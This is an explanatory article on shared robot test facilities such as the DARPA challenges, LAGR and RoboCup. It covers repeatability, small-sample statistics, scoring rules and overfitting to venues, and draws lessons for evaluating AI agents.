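# Shared test facilities for robots and what they teach about evaluating AI agents

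## What a shared robot testbed is and the terms needed to judge one

A shared robot testbed is a physical site, an apparatus or a fleet of robots on which several developers test their systems under the same rules. Testbeds vary widely. In 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sent driverless vehicles onto a desert course. RoboCup, a competition that began in 1997, has robots play football and fetch things in mock flats. The European project EUROBENCH built test laboratories for exoskeletons and humanoids. Since 2025 developers have also been able to send a control program over the internet to large fleets of robot arms.

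Other branches of AI can compare systems without a shared test facility. In image recognition, for example, researchers can download the same test pictures and compare scores. A robot changes its surroundings as it acts, so it can't be graded on a fixed set of pictures, and the same model can produce different outcomes on the same set-up, as *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues, 2026) points out. Simulation is repeatable and costs little, but it can't fully replace tests on physical robots. It models contact between objects crudely, and *ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026) warns that strong results in simulation often overestimate how well a system will do in the real world.

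### What goes on trial

Shared robot testbeds mostly evaluate *policies*. A policy is the program, usually a trained model, that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. Its *embodiment* is the particular body it controls, with its arms, grippers and cameras. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a policy trained on images, text and robot data. It takes a written instruction ("put the cup on the shelf") and outputs movements. A *rollout* is one attempt at one task, from a set starting state to success, failure or timeout.

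Some newer general-purpose policies of this kind work without retraining in rooms their developers never saw, so outsiders can test them. An earlier multi-laboratory benchmark required researchers to retrain their policies for every new institution and task, according to *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025).

Outside groups now test software as well as robots. An *AI agent* is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a robot's controls. The *scaffold* is the software that makes the model an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. A better scaffold may raise the same model's score, much as a better gripper may raise a robot's. A *third-party evaluator* is an organization that tests a system it did not build and does not report to those who built it.

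### Why laboratories could not compare results

Suppose one laboratory reports that its robot folds a shirt 80% of the time, and another reports 60%. We can't tell from the percentages alone why the first is higher. The first laboratory may have a better policy, but it may also have a better gripper, a stiffer shirt, a better-placed lamp, a student who lays out the shirt more carefully between attempts, or a looser definition of "folded".

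These differences can swamp what researchers want to measure. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) describes a policy for a shirt task that succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts. After the laboratory was reorganised, the same policy was run eight more times from the same starting positions and failed every time. Robots of the same model also differ because manufacturing is imperfect. Atreya and colleagues list scene layout and lighting among the other things that are hard to reproduce.

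People also add variation. Someone has to put the objects back after each rollout, and *RoboChallenge* (2025) found that testers who had learned where a policy tended to succeed got better results from it. Someone also has to decide what counts as success. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* warns against scoring without an explicit criterion, using the example of three of its authors watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. Observers might disagree about whether the robot succeeded if two cubes landed on the counter. Gläßer and colleagues avoid such disagreements in their tests by counting a door as open only once it has moved at least 10 cm.

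One early remedy was to send researchers the same objects. *Benchmarking in Manipulation Research* (2015) introduced the YCB set of household items, with written protocols and a request that users report their robot, their gripper and the reasons for failed attempts. Shared objects help, but everything else still varies, and Chen and colleagues note that readers of a paper have little assurance that its authors followed the protocol. *RB2* (Dasari, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a trade-off in which fixing the hardware and objects makes results reproducible but narrow, while loosening the rules makes them no longer reproducible.

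The same problem was worse for walking machines. In *Assessing Bipedal Locomotion*, which introduces 16 articles on how to measure them, Torricelli, Veneman and colleagues (2019) observed that researchers had applied the great majority of published methods to a single device or a particular experimental setting. Many claimed their metrics would work elsewhere, but very few had shown it.

### Four ways of sharing a test

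Chen and colleagues sort past efforts into object sets, competitions and simulations. For judging how far to trust a result, it is more useful to ask who owns the robot, who sets the task, who runs the trial and who scores it. These questions divide shared physical testing into four forms: competitions such as RoboCup; standing facilities such as EUROBENCH's; fleets that one host keeps and outsiders use over the internet, as in the Real Robot Challenge; and networks such as RoboArena, in which many laboratories each contribute a robot and some labour.

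| Form | Owns the robot | Sets the task | Runs the trial | Scores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition (RoboCup) | The team | The organiser | The team, at the organiser's venue | The organiser's judges |
| Standing facility (EUROBENCH) | The developer; the facility owns the test apparatus | The facility | Facility staff together with the developer | The facility's instruments and staff |
| Remote fleet (Real Robot Challenge) | The host | The host | The host, using the developer's policy | The host |
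| Many-site network (RoboArena) | Each site | The local evaluator, or a central body | The local evaluator | The local evaluator, or a central body |

The cells matter because each one can introduce a bias into a result or remove one. At a competition, all the teams face the same course on the same days, and the audience can see what happened. But each team has to build, ship and repair a whole robot, which keeps many out, and Chen and colleagues say that a one-off event is difficult to recreate afterwards. With a remote fleet, teams don't have to ship a robot. A remote fleet also removes the variation that arises when each laboratory builds its own copy of a set-up, which *RoboColosseum* (2026) gives as an argument for shared hardware. However, a host can maintain only so many kinds of robot and so many tasks, which limits the range of what a fleet can test.

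A network regains breadth by letting conditions differ. RoboArena's evaluators choose their own scenes and tasks, and they never learn which policies they are running. Their basic unit is the *pairwise comparison*, in which two systems try the same task one after the other and a judge says which did better. Conditions therefore need to match only within each pair. These comparisons produce a ranking, but Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) caution in *Physical AI* that such a ranking does not give the probability of success on a fixed task, which a buyer would need when deciding on deployment.

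### Repeatability and reproducibility

Measurement science has two words for agreement between results, and robotics papers need both. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 1994) defines *repeatability* as the closeness of agreement between successive measurements of the same quantity under the same conditions, meaning the same procedure, observer, instrument and location, within a short time. *Reproducibility* is the closeness of agreement when conditions change. The current international vocabulary, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains, lists different locations, operators and measuring systems among these changes. A claim of reproducibility should specify what changed, because a result can hold with a new operator and still fail at a new site.

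Kitchen scales show the difference between repeatability and reproducibility. A cook weighs a bag of flour five times in two minutes and gets readings between 998 and 1,002 grams, which is good repeatability. A neighbour then weighs the same bag on another set of scales and gets 1,030 grams, which is poor reproducibility. The cook could not have predicted this from the first five readings, and still can't tell which scales are right. One set may have what NIST calls a systematic error, an offset that averaging more readings doesn't remove.

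For a robot, the quantity is usually a success rate, so a single measurement requires a batch of rollouts. Repeatability is how closely the results agree when the same people test the same system again on the same set-up. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when other people test it at another site or on another copy of the set-up. The two are not always easy to separate. The shirt policy that went from 13 of 20 to 0 of 8 was tested in the same laboratory both times, but the reorganisation had in effect made the room another copy of the set-up.

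### Three problems

Results that do not repeat are one of three problems that recur across shared testbeds, whatever the decade and whatever the machine.

*Overfitting to the venue* means making gains that depend on features of the test site, such as its objects, staff or rules, and that vanish elsewhere. Teams that return to the same course get to know it. A simulated benchmark can isolate the effect, because an auditor can change one thing and keep the rest fixed. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* with CALVIN, a simulated table on which a policy attempts chains of five tasks. The official test always starts the blocks in the same positions. When they drew new positions from the range used in training, one policy's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks to 3.14. The usual defence against overfitting is a *held-out test*,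 whose tasks, objects or terrain the developers have not seen.

The remaining problem is a poorly chosen metric, one that measures something other than the ability people take it to measure. On LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, a policy can score well on most of the tasks without understanding instructions. Jiang and colleagues built a small model that could not read and instead looked up each task by its number. It came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of the benchmark's four parts. They conclude that high-scoring policies may well understand instructions, but that the score is not evidence that they do.

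Simple success rates can also mislead in other ways. Gao and colleagues point out that 90% success with retries is not the same as 90% at the first attempt. A pass or fail result also doesn't show how far a robot got, which is why the YCB protocols recommended partial points in 2015. A *progress score* gives this partial credit for the stages of a task completed. It belongs alongside the full success rate, not in place of it, because a robot that completes each of five stages 90% of the time finishes the whole task only about 59% of the time.

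Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. A fixed course makes results easy to compare, but it also lets teams train their robots for that particular course. Using a new course for every test prevents this, but then a robot's score depends partly on which course it happens to get.

### How much ten rollouts can show

Luck enters even when nothing about the test changes. Take a policy that succeeds in 5 of 10 rollouts. Its observed rate is 50%, but its true rate, the one that an endless series of rollouts would approach, could be a good deal higher or lower. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates. It keeps every rate that lies within *z* standard errors of the observed one, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error at that rate. With *k* successes in *n* rollouts and *p̂* = *k*/*n*, its two ends are

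$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a 95% interval *z* is about 1.96, which means that if many laboratories repeated the experiment and each computed its own interval, roughly 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Putting in 5 of 10 gives a centre of 0.50 and a margin of 0.26, so the interval runs from about 24% to 76%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) prints the same figures in a table for every possible score out of ten. Even a perfect 10 out of 10 leaves the true rate anywhere from 72% up. (The simpler textbook formula, *p̂* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would give a perfect score no margin at all, which is absurd.)

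For 50 successes in 100 trials, the margin shrinks to just under 0.10, so the interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Running ten times as many trials makes the interval a little less than three times narrower.

A second policy that succeeds in 7 of 10 rollouts, two more than the first, has an interval from 40% to 89% and would rank higher on a leaderboard. But two policies that both have a true success rate of 50% will finish at least two successes apart in about half of all ten-rollout comparisons, so the ranking is almost no evidence that the second policy is better. If the scores were 50 and 70 out of 100, the intervals would not overlap and we could put some trust in the ranking.

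Policies with closer success rates take far more rollouts to tell apart. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a true rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent rollouts per policy, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing policies in matched pairs, where both face the same starting conditions, reduces the number needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) puts the number of matched pairs needed to detect a twenty-point difference at 57. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 rollouts per task when comparing policies task by task. That is enough to estimate a single success rate to within ten points, but too few to distinguish policies with similar rates.

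Common practice falls well short of these numbers. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that papers on such hands typically run 10 to 20 real trials per condition and give no confidence intervals. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* repeats a warning from a Toyota Research Institute team that there is a significant risk that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". Small samples can still expose a large change. The shirt policy succeeded in 13 of its 28 rollouts but failed in all eight of the later ones. If the successes had fallen at random among the 28, this would happen only about once in 500 times.

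The interval also has a blind spot. It assumes that every rollout is an independent draw at the same underlying rate, and rollouts on one shelf or one table are not draws from the world's shelves and tables. Gläßer and colleagues separate the two sources of luck. If a robot attempts each task *J* times on each of *K* randomly chosen layouts, the variance of its average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{layout}} + B/J}{K}$$

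where σ²<sub>layout</sub> is how much the robot's true success rate varies from one layout to the next, and *B* is the noise between attempts on a single layout. More attempts per layout shrink only *B*/*J*. More layouts shrink everything.

They tried this with two robots in two countries, Spot, a four-legged machine with an arm, and Stretch, a slim wheeled one. Both opened the drawers of IKEA shelves. On the same layouts, Spot succeeded 92.7% of the time and Stretch 58.1%. But on one small random selection of layouts Spot succeeded only 65.0% of the time, and on a different selection Stretch succeeded 70.7% of the time. A laboratory that compared those two numbers would have ranked the robots in the wrong order. A laboratory with time for a hundred rollouts does better to rebuild the shelf often and try each drawer once or twice than to repeat the same few drawers.

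## DARPA's robot challenges, 2004 to 2021

DARPA has tested outside teams' robotics work in two ways. In its prize contests, teams brought their own robots to a course and got one or two runs. In a research programme called LAGR, teams sent in only code, and government staff ran it every month on identical robots, over ground the programmers had never seen. The contests are far better known, but LAGR is closer to what a third-party evaluator does, and it avoided several of the contests' weaknesses.

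### The desert races

The first Grand Challenge, on 13 March 2004, offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to cross a stretch of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. According to DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006), the route was 142 miles long and the best vehicle covered about 7 of them. Fifteen vehicles started. One crashed into a fence, one reversed when it came to sagebrush, and some didn't move. The leading vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University, took a hairpin bend too fast.

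A day later, the agency announced a rematch (DARPA, 2014), and 195 teams applied. DARPA staff watched videos from 136 teams and visited 118. At each visit, the team's vehicle drove a standard course of about 200 metres three times. The staff invited 43 teams to an eight-day qualifying event at a racetrack and sent 23 on to the desert. From late July 2005 they closed the area around the 132-mile route to teams, and they gave out the exact route only two hours before each vehicle's start on 8 October, so no team could rehearse it.

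Five vehicles finished. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won the $2 million prize in 6 hours 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the next. Four of the five came in under ten hours. The other, a big truck called TerraMax, stopped at sunset, sat in the desert overnight with its engine running and finished the next day. (Accounts that mention four finishers leave the truck out.)

DARPA told Congress that in 19 months the teams had gone from covering 5% of the route to four finishes within the time limit. The teams did improve, but the distances from the two races are hard to compare because the courses differed. Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* notes that the second race went through a different part of the desert. According to Wikipedia's *DARPA Grand Challenge (2005)*, the 2004 course had some very sharp switchbacks near the beginning, whereas DARPA described the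 2005 route as starting on a dry lake bed and ending with a steep, narrow pass beside a sheer drop. Because a vehicle's first serious mistake usually ended its run, a difficult bend at mile 7 can keep every team's distance short, while the same bend at mile 125 has little effect on the recorded distances.

Still, the order of the obstacles can't explain how five vehicles got all the way along a route with more than 50 turns of at least 90 degrees. What a single finish leaves open is how often the vehicle would do it again. Suppose run-ending mistakes come at random, once every *m* miles on average. The chance of finishing a route of *L* miles is then

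$$P(\text{finish}) = e^{-L/m}$$

Over 132 miles, a vehicle that makes such a mistake every 100 miles on average finishes 27% of the time, compared with 88% for a vehicle that makes one every 1,000 miles. Despite this tenfold difference in reliability, either vehicle could plausibly finish a single race.

DARPA had some evidence that the results weren't mostly luck. Teams that did well in the videos, the site visits and the qualifying event also tended to do well in the desert, though the report to Congress gives no correlation figures. The full table of distances is more informative than the list of finishers because it shows how the typical finalist did. By late 2005, a handful of teams could get a car to drive itself across a desert, but the middle vehicle of the 23 covered only 26 miles, about a fifth of the route.

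People inside DARPA held two views of what the race had tested. The report to Congress concluded that it showed "conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at militarily useful distances and speeds. *How DARPA Structures Its Robotics Programs to Improve Locomotion and Navigation* (Jackel, Hackett and colleagues, 2007) described the same race as on-road navigation, along a path with few obstacles and with waypoints accurate to a few metres. It said that robots still fared poorly in rough country with waypoints far apart. The second view seems better, because the route file supplied much of the route that a robot would have to find for itself in unmapped terrain.

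The Urban Challenge of 2007 moved the cars from the desert to streets with other vehicles, which made the task more realistic but the entrants harder to compare. A desert track is much the same for every car on a given day. In traffic, what a car meets at a junction depends on which other vehicles arrive and how they are driven, so two entrants on the same streets don't take quite the same test.

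### LAGR: sending in code instead of robots

Jackel, who created LAGR as a DARPA programme manager, and his colleagues criticised how their field usually tested robots. Each team built its own vehicle, so nobody could tell whether a better result came from better software. The test was often one large demonstration at the end of a project, too late for the developers to learn from it. At worst, they wrote, the testers chose conditions that made success likely. They also cited a National Academies report that found off-road speed in complex terrain had only doubled in a decade.

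LAGR (Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles) began in 2004 and worked like this:

1. DARPA gave each of eight teams two copies of the same wheeled robot, a 100-kilogram machine with stereo cameras, GPS and a bumper sensor. The robots came with a working navigation program, the *baseline*, which was state of the art in 2004. Teams could replace any part of it with their own code.
2. The teams had three months to get used to the robot. According to NREC's *Learning Robots*, a page by the Carnegie Mellon centre that built the machines, four hours of training were enough for them to program basic obstacle avoidance the same day.
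3. Every month, each team sent its code to a government test group.
4. The test group loaded the code onto its own robot of the same build and ran a series of trials on a course about 100 metres long. It changed the course each month. About 70% of the tests took place at Fort Belvoir in Virginia and the rest in New Hampshire and Texas, where the vegetation and ground were different.
5. The group also ran the baseline program on the course, and divided the team's average speed by the baseline's.
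6. Teams watched live video of the tests and afterwards received complete logs, including the other teams' runs.

The division in step 5 is clever because the course changes every month, so a bad score may just mean a hard course. Suppose the baseline drives across a meadow at 1.0 metre per second and a team's program drives at 1.5. Next month, in thick scrub, the baseline drives at 0.4 and the team's program at 0.6. The team seems to have got much worse in raw speed, but its ratio to the baseline is still 1.5.

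The ratio is an imperfect correction because whatever slows the baseline may not slow every other program to the same degree. Robots of that period saw only a short way ahead and could get caught in dead ends. If the baseline got stuck in one, any team that had fixed this fault would score very well, regardless of the rest of its program. Varying the sites and averaging over several months reduces this problem, but one month's ratio could still be misleading.

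DARPA also set the pass mark in advance. To stay in the programme, a team had to beat the baseline by 10% on two of the last three tests of the first 18-month phase. All eight did, at speeds between 1.2 and 2.2 times the baseline's. DARPA set the bar low so that teams could try risky ideas. Since the teams weren't competing for a limited number of places, they could also share methods and even code without putting their own contracts at risk. According to NIST's *DARPA Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR) Project (Concluded)*, DARPA suggested in the second phase that every team give its best algorithms to NIST, which also builds test apparatus for robots and had joined LAGR outside the competition.

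Jackel and colleagues say that LAGR cut the time needed to double performance from ten years to less than three. This is the weakest claim in their paper, because only the faster teams had doubled the baseline's speed, the ten-year figure comes from different vehicles on different terrain, and the people making the comparison had run the programme. The monthly ranking of eight programs on one kind of robot is much better evidence, but only about that kind of robot.

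A sister programme, Learning Locomotion, did the same for walking. Six teams wrote code for LittleDog, a 3-kilogram four-legged robot that had to cross boards of artificial terrain. Teams got a copy of each board only after DARPA had used it in a test. The boards were expensive, so DARPA sometimes had to reuse one, and its staff then turned or tilted it "to foil attempts at scripted runs". They evidently assumed that a team that could memorise a board would do so.

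*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, written by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, who were among the entrants, describes how behaviours that had worked perfectly in their own laboratory failed or became erratic on the supposedly identical set-up at DARPA's site. Other teams frequently had the same trouble. The results were not reproducible even when the same code ran on a nominally identical robot and board. A team that tested only in its own laboratory would have reported the good result in good faith.

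The government group was a third-party evaluator, though not a disinterested one, since DARPA paid the teams and wanted the programme to succeed. The tests were cheap enough to repeat because nobody had to ship a robot or fly a team across the country, so DARPA could run them every month on its own timetable. Handing out complete logs did little harm in LAGR because the next course was always new, though it would have ruined a fixed test.

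### The Robotics Challenge finals

After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, in which robots were of little use, DARPA went back to prizes. The finals of its Robotics Challenge took place in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015. Krotkov and colleagues, who organised them, give the official account in *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma, 2018). Twenty-three teams took part. Within an hour, each robot had to:

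- drive a small utility vehicle down a lane
- get out of it
- open a door and go through
- turn a valve
- cut a hole in a wall
- do a surprise task
- cross rubble
- climb four steps

Each task was worth one point, and ties were broken by which team had scored its last point earliest. Each team had one run on each of two days, and only the better run counted. Teams knew roughly what the tasks would be but didn't see the course until they arrived, and the surprise task changed overnight from a lever to a plug. When a robot fell, its team could set it back on its feet but lost at least ten minutes.

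| Team | Points (of 8) | Time of last point |
|---|---|---|
| KAIST | 8 | 44:28 |
| IHMC Robotics | 8 | 50:26 |
| Tartan Rescue | 8 | 55:15 |
| NimbRo Rescue | 7 | 34:00 |
| RoboSimian | 7 | 47:59 |
| MIT | 7 | 50:25 |
| WPI-CMU | 7 | 56:06 |

The other 16 teams scored between 0 and 6, and four scored 0. Krotkov and colleagues counted 26 falls, 14 on the first day and 12 on the second, which is more than one for every two runs. Only Tartan Rescue's robot, CHIMP, got up without human help. In an informal trial, an unathletic person finished the whole course in about 2 minutes, roughly 20 times faster than the winner.

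#### Degraded communications

The robots had human operators, who sat out of sight of the course. DARPA degraded the connection between them to test how much the robots could do on their own. During the four tasks that counted as indoors, the fast link from the robot worked for one second at a time, with blackouts of up to 30 seconds in between. A slow link of 9,600 bits per second stayed on throughout. The blackouts got shorter as the hour went on and ended after about 45 minutes. DARPA expected that a robot able to act by itself would keep working during the blackouts while the others waited.

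The DARPA Robotics Challenge finals showed less autonomy than DARPA had hoped. In their preface, Spenko and colleagues describe it as modest and attribute this partly to the rules. The communications blackouts were predictable, teams could use any number of operators, and there were few enough tasks to practise each one. Well-practised operators could therefore earn points meant to reward the robot's own abilities. Atkeson and colleagues, writing as entrants, similarly report that teams made up for weak perception by relying too heavily on the operator and the slow communications link.

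#### How many failures were the operators' fault

Atkeson and colleagues asked the teams to report what had gone wrong, and checked the videos. They conclude that operator errors explain "a large fraction" of the errors, but give no percentage. They report that each of the top six teams had at least one major operator error, which led to a fall, a long delay, a reset or a failed task. The reports were voluntary, and people notice a wrong button press more easily than a hidden bug, so the true share could be quite a bit higher or lower. IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU also had bugs that extensive testing on replicas of the course had missed, and these caused falls or other trouble in Pomona.

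An outside group also studied the operators. In *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) recorded task attempts, times and critical incidents and compared them with how each team controlled its robot. Their results suggest that teams did better when they balanced the work between operator and robot and combined several sensors in one display. This is a correlation among a couple of dozen very different robots, but it doesn't depend on what the teams chose to report.

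#### What one run a day can establish

A single good run is enough to show that something is possible. In June 2015, three robots each did all eight tasks within an hour on a course that their developers didn't control, which no robot had been shown to do before.

The 2015 finals show little about how reliable each robot was. IHMC's robot fell on the stairs on the first day and completed everything in its other run. For one success in two attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 9% to 91%. Krotkov and colleagues admit that with so few runs "chance played a significant role" in the ranking. They would have liked ten or more per team, but that would have stretched the event from two days to two weeks. The falls are more solid evidence because they come from all the teams together, and more than 40 runs show quite a lot about the state of humanoid robots in 2015.

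Counting only the better run also favours erratic robots. Suppose one robot always scores 7, while another scores 8 with probability 0.4 and otherwise falls over early and scores 2. The erratic robot averages only 4.4 points, so the steady one would be a much better choice at a damaged reactor. But the erratic robot has a 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 chance of scoring 8 at least once in two runs, so it would win nearly two contests out of three.

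In *No Falls, No Resets*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report that their WPI-CMU robot scored 14 of a possible 16 points over the two days in Pomona without falling. It came seventh, behind CHIMP, which came third despite having two very different runs and falling in one of them.

#### How the points shaped strategy

Teams were ranked first by points and then by time, so it made sense for most of them to go slowly. WPI-CMU chose to do this, and its first run ended about 30 seconds before the limit. CHIMP's operators tried to go as fast as possible. Atkeson and colleagues found no sign that fast movement itself made any robot fall, but hurrying caused problems for operators.

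Under this rule, NimbRo Rescue finished behind a team that took 55 minutes. It had seven points after 34 minutes, well before any other team with seven, but it never attempted the stairs. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) explains that the team had run short of development time and that debris had become entangled with the robot in the second run. It also reports that the robot climbed stairs in 149 seconds in the laboratory directly afterwards. That may well be true, but shared tests exist to replace results that teams report from their own laboratories.

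Robots earned the same points for a task however they completed it. One robot fell out of the vehicle and got full credit for getting out. For the rubble task, teams could choose between tilted concrete blocks and loose debris, and the debris was easy to push through with wheels or tracks. Two of the top three teams moved mainly on wheels or tracks. Krotkov and colleagues concede that heavier debris might have favoured the walkers. The result shows that wheels did well on this course, but a buyer can't infer from it whether wheels or legs are better in a collapsed building.

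Many teams had also fitted their robots to their own copy of the course. KAIST, the eventual winner, had trouble because the drill bit in Pomona was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Spenko and colleagues mention several failures that followed from late, minor changes to a task. The venue's equipment could also fail. WPI-CMU's operators lost DARPA's link to their robot for at least six minutes in front of the stairs, and the clock kept running.

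### The Subterranean Challenge

In its next robot contest, from 2018 to 2021, DARPA had teams of robots search underground for backpacks, mobile phones, dummy survivors and a gas leak. It allowed each team one human supervisor, whereas the Robotics Challenge had set no limit. Each round took place at a different venue.

*NeBula* (2021), by the entrant Team CoSTAR, describes the scoring in the early rounds. Each course held 20 objects, and a team got a point if its robots recognised an object, placed it within 5 metres of its true position and got the report back to base within the one-hour limit. Each team could submit only 25 reports, which discouraged guessing. Because there was no map, the score was a harder test of navigation than the 5-metre margin suggests. If a robot's estimate of its position drifts by 1% of the distance it travels, it will be 5 metres out after half a kilometre.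 Unless it corrects the estimate, it can then find objects without scoring. However, a report that was 10 centimetres out scored the same as one that was 4.9 metres out.

#### A new venue each time

The tunnel round took place in a mine and the urban round in the Satsop power plant in Washington State. Because of the pandemic, the cave round was held only in simulation, according to DARPA (2021). For the final, in September 2021, DARPA built a course in a huge cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, that combined all three environments. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes a single sloping entrance tunnel that opened onto three passages, one for each environment, with cross-connections further in. Eight teams brought robots. Each had two half-hour preliminary runs and then a one-hour prize run. Staff completely rearranged the course between the two preliminary days,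 according to DARPA's *Subterranean Challenge* (2021).

A robot tuned to mine tunnels would have done badly in a power plant with stairs, and a robot tuned to either would have faced caves in the final, so teams changed their machines. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) explains that CoSTAR relied more on its legged robots for Louisville because the passages were narrow and cluttered and had many small steps. Changing the venue is useful because the way to prepare for an unknown place is to build a robot that can cope with many different places.

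But only the terrain was held out, in the sense used in the previous section. DARPA told teams before each event which kinds of object to look for, according to *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021), a paper by the Czech entrants. A team could train its vision system to detect just those objects and do well without being good at finding other things.

#### The tie

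The final course held 40 objects. CERBERUS, a team built around four walking robots, found 23 of them. CSIRO Data61, from Australia, ran last that day, picked up speed near the end and also found 23. The tie went to the team that had scored its last point earlier. CERBERUS had done so with more than a minute left and CSIRO Data61 with under 30 seconds left, so CERBERUS won the $2 million first prize and CSIRO Data61 received $1 million.

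This is a fair way to award a prize, because everyone knew the rule, but it gives almost no evidence about which system was better. A stuck door or a slow start could easily cause a half-minute difference in an hour. Better evidence that both teams were good is that they were also first and second after the first preliminary day, which used a different layout.

The metric left out other things that a rescue service might care about. Carnegie Mellon's entry, Team Explorer, came fourth with 17 points, although the university says it explored more of the course than any other team. MARBLE came third with 18. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) reports that MARBLE's human supervisor used the robots' camera images to score seven of those points. The supervisor also intervened manually five times, and radio contact was better than the team had expected.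 MARBLE's score therefore reflects the combined work of the robots and a person, and it might have been lower if worse radio contact had kept some of the robots' findings from reaching the surface.

#### The virtual track

DARPA ran a parallel contest in simulation, for which teams submitted software. Dynamo, a self-funded team of one person, won the $750,000 first prize. Four teams entered both tracks of the final, and DARPA's scores for them look odd side by side.

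| Team | Physical robots | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| MARBLE | 18 | 30 |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | 7 | 215 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 2 | 212 |
| Robotika | 2 | 135 |

The simulation scores are higher because they add up runs in several virtual worlds, so only the rankings can be compared. MARBLE ranked first of the four teams with real robots and last in simulation, while CTU-CRAS-NORLAB beat the other two in both. Coordinated Robotics placed third among all teams in the virtual contest and tied for last in the physical one.

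Four teams are too few to show that simulation predicts nothing, and they didn't put the same effort into both tracks. DARPA paid for MARBLE's physical entry, but not for its virtual one. Money probably matters a lot, because a self-funded team can write excellent search software and still lack the robots to run it in a mine. The virtual track removed the cost of hardware, but it also removed the breakdowns, mud and failed radios, and coping with those is a large part of what makes a robot useful underground. The two tracks therefore tested different things, and a good score in one can't replace a score in the other.

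### One good day

The standing objection to all these prizes is that they reward one good day. CoSTAR's loss in the final is a fair example. A broken camera disabled its object scoring in the first preliminary run, and in the prize run it had several failures deploying its robots and came fifth with 13 points. CoSTAR's paper understandably takes its quantitative results from the second preliminary run, but readers can't tell which of the three runs was typical.

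The problem also arises outside DARPA. *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (2024) questions whether the results of a later contest for remotely operated robots were valid or reliable. Teams had at most two runs, judges scored partly on subjective impressions, nobody experienced the course conditions until a day before the competition, and one failed task ended the run.

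DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, gave the agency's bluntest answer to this criticism after the failed 2004 race. "It didn't matter to us if anybody completed the course," he told Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004); the aim was to get people interested in the problem. The races did that well. Applications rose from 106 to 195, and Spenko and colleagues call the driving challenges a key springboard for the self-driving car industry. Tether's answer is a good defence of holding a contest, but it doesn't justify reading the ranking as a measurement, and if anything he concedes the criticism.

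Krotkov and colleagues' answer is about cost, and it is harder to dismiss. Shared physical tests are expensive. The 2005 race cost DARPA about $7.8 million on top of the prize and took more than 200 people in its last two weeks, all to give each of 23 vehicles one run in the desert. (DARPA has since carried the prize format over to software agents, in its AI Cyber Challenge.)

Another answer is that teams were also tested before the final event. The 2005 vehicles first went through site visits and a qualifying event. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) reports that the Czech team in the Subterranean Challenge won DARPA funding for the final through consistent results in two earlier rounds, and spent the money on better hardware. This is the most convincing of the replies, because it points to evidence that DARPA already had. The agency could have published the earlier results beside the final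 ranking and let readers judge how consistent each team was. Instead, it awarded the prize on the last run alone, or in 2015 on the better of two runs.

Researchers can do more runs when no prize is at stake. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson et al., 2022) compares robots working with an operator to robots working alone, using 16 search-and-rescue missions adapted from the Subterranean Challenge. In one autonomous run, an operator watched a Spot robot get into a situation it shouldn't have been in and remarked that a human would normally have stepped in to resolve it.

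## RoboCup and the standard tests that grew around it

DARPA ran each of its robot contests for only a few years, but RoboCup has been an annual event since 1997. Its declared aim is for humanoid robots to beat the human world champions at football by 2050. In 2006 it drew 440 teams from 35 countries (Wisspeintner, van der Zant and colleagues, 2009, *RoboCup@Home*). Many teams come back year after year, which gives them time to tune their robots to the event and gives the organisers time to notice and change the rules.

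### Football with identical robots

In RoboCup's Middle Size League, teams design their own robots, so a team can win with better wheels as well as better software. The Standard Platform League required every team to use the same model so that a match would mainly compare software. DARPA used identical robots in LAGR for the same reason. The league's early rule books were for a four-legged Sony robot, and later ones for the NAO, a small humanoid with two cameras.

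Identical robots didn't stop teams from tuning to the venue. For years the ball was orange and the goals were yellow, so a robot could find the ball by looking for an orange patch. This method depended on the lighting, because the same orange gives different pixel values under different lamps. The floor mattered too. Röfer, Laue and colleagues (2019) write in *B-Human 2019* that their team from Bremen used to adjust a fallen robot's get-up movements by hand for the carpet at each competition, and sometimes for individual robots.

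The league then removed many of these aids. The dates for 2015 and 2016 come from Röfer, Laue and Richter-Klug (2016), in *B-Human 2016*.

| Year | Rule change | Tuning that stopped working |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | White goals replace yellow ones | Finding the goal by its colour |
| 2016 | A black-and-white ball replaces the orange one | Finding the ball by its colour |
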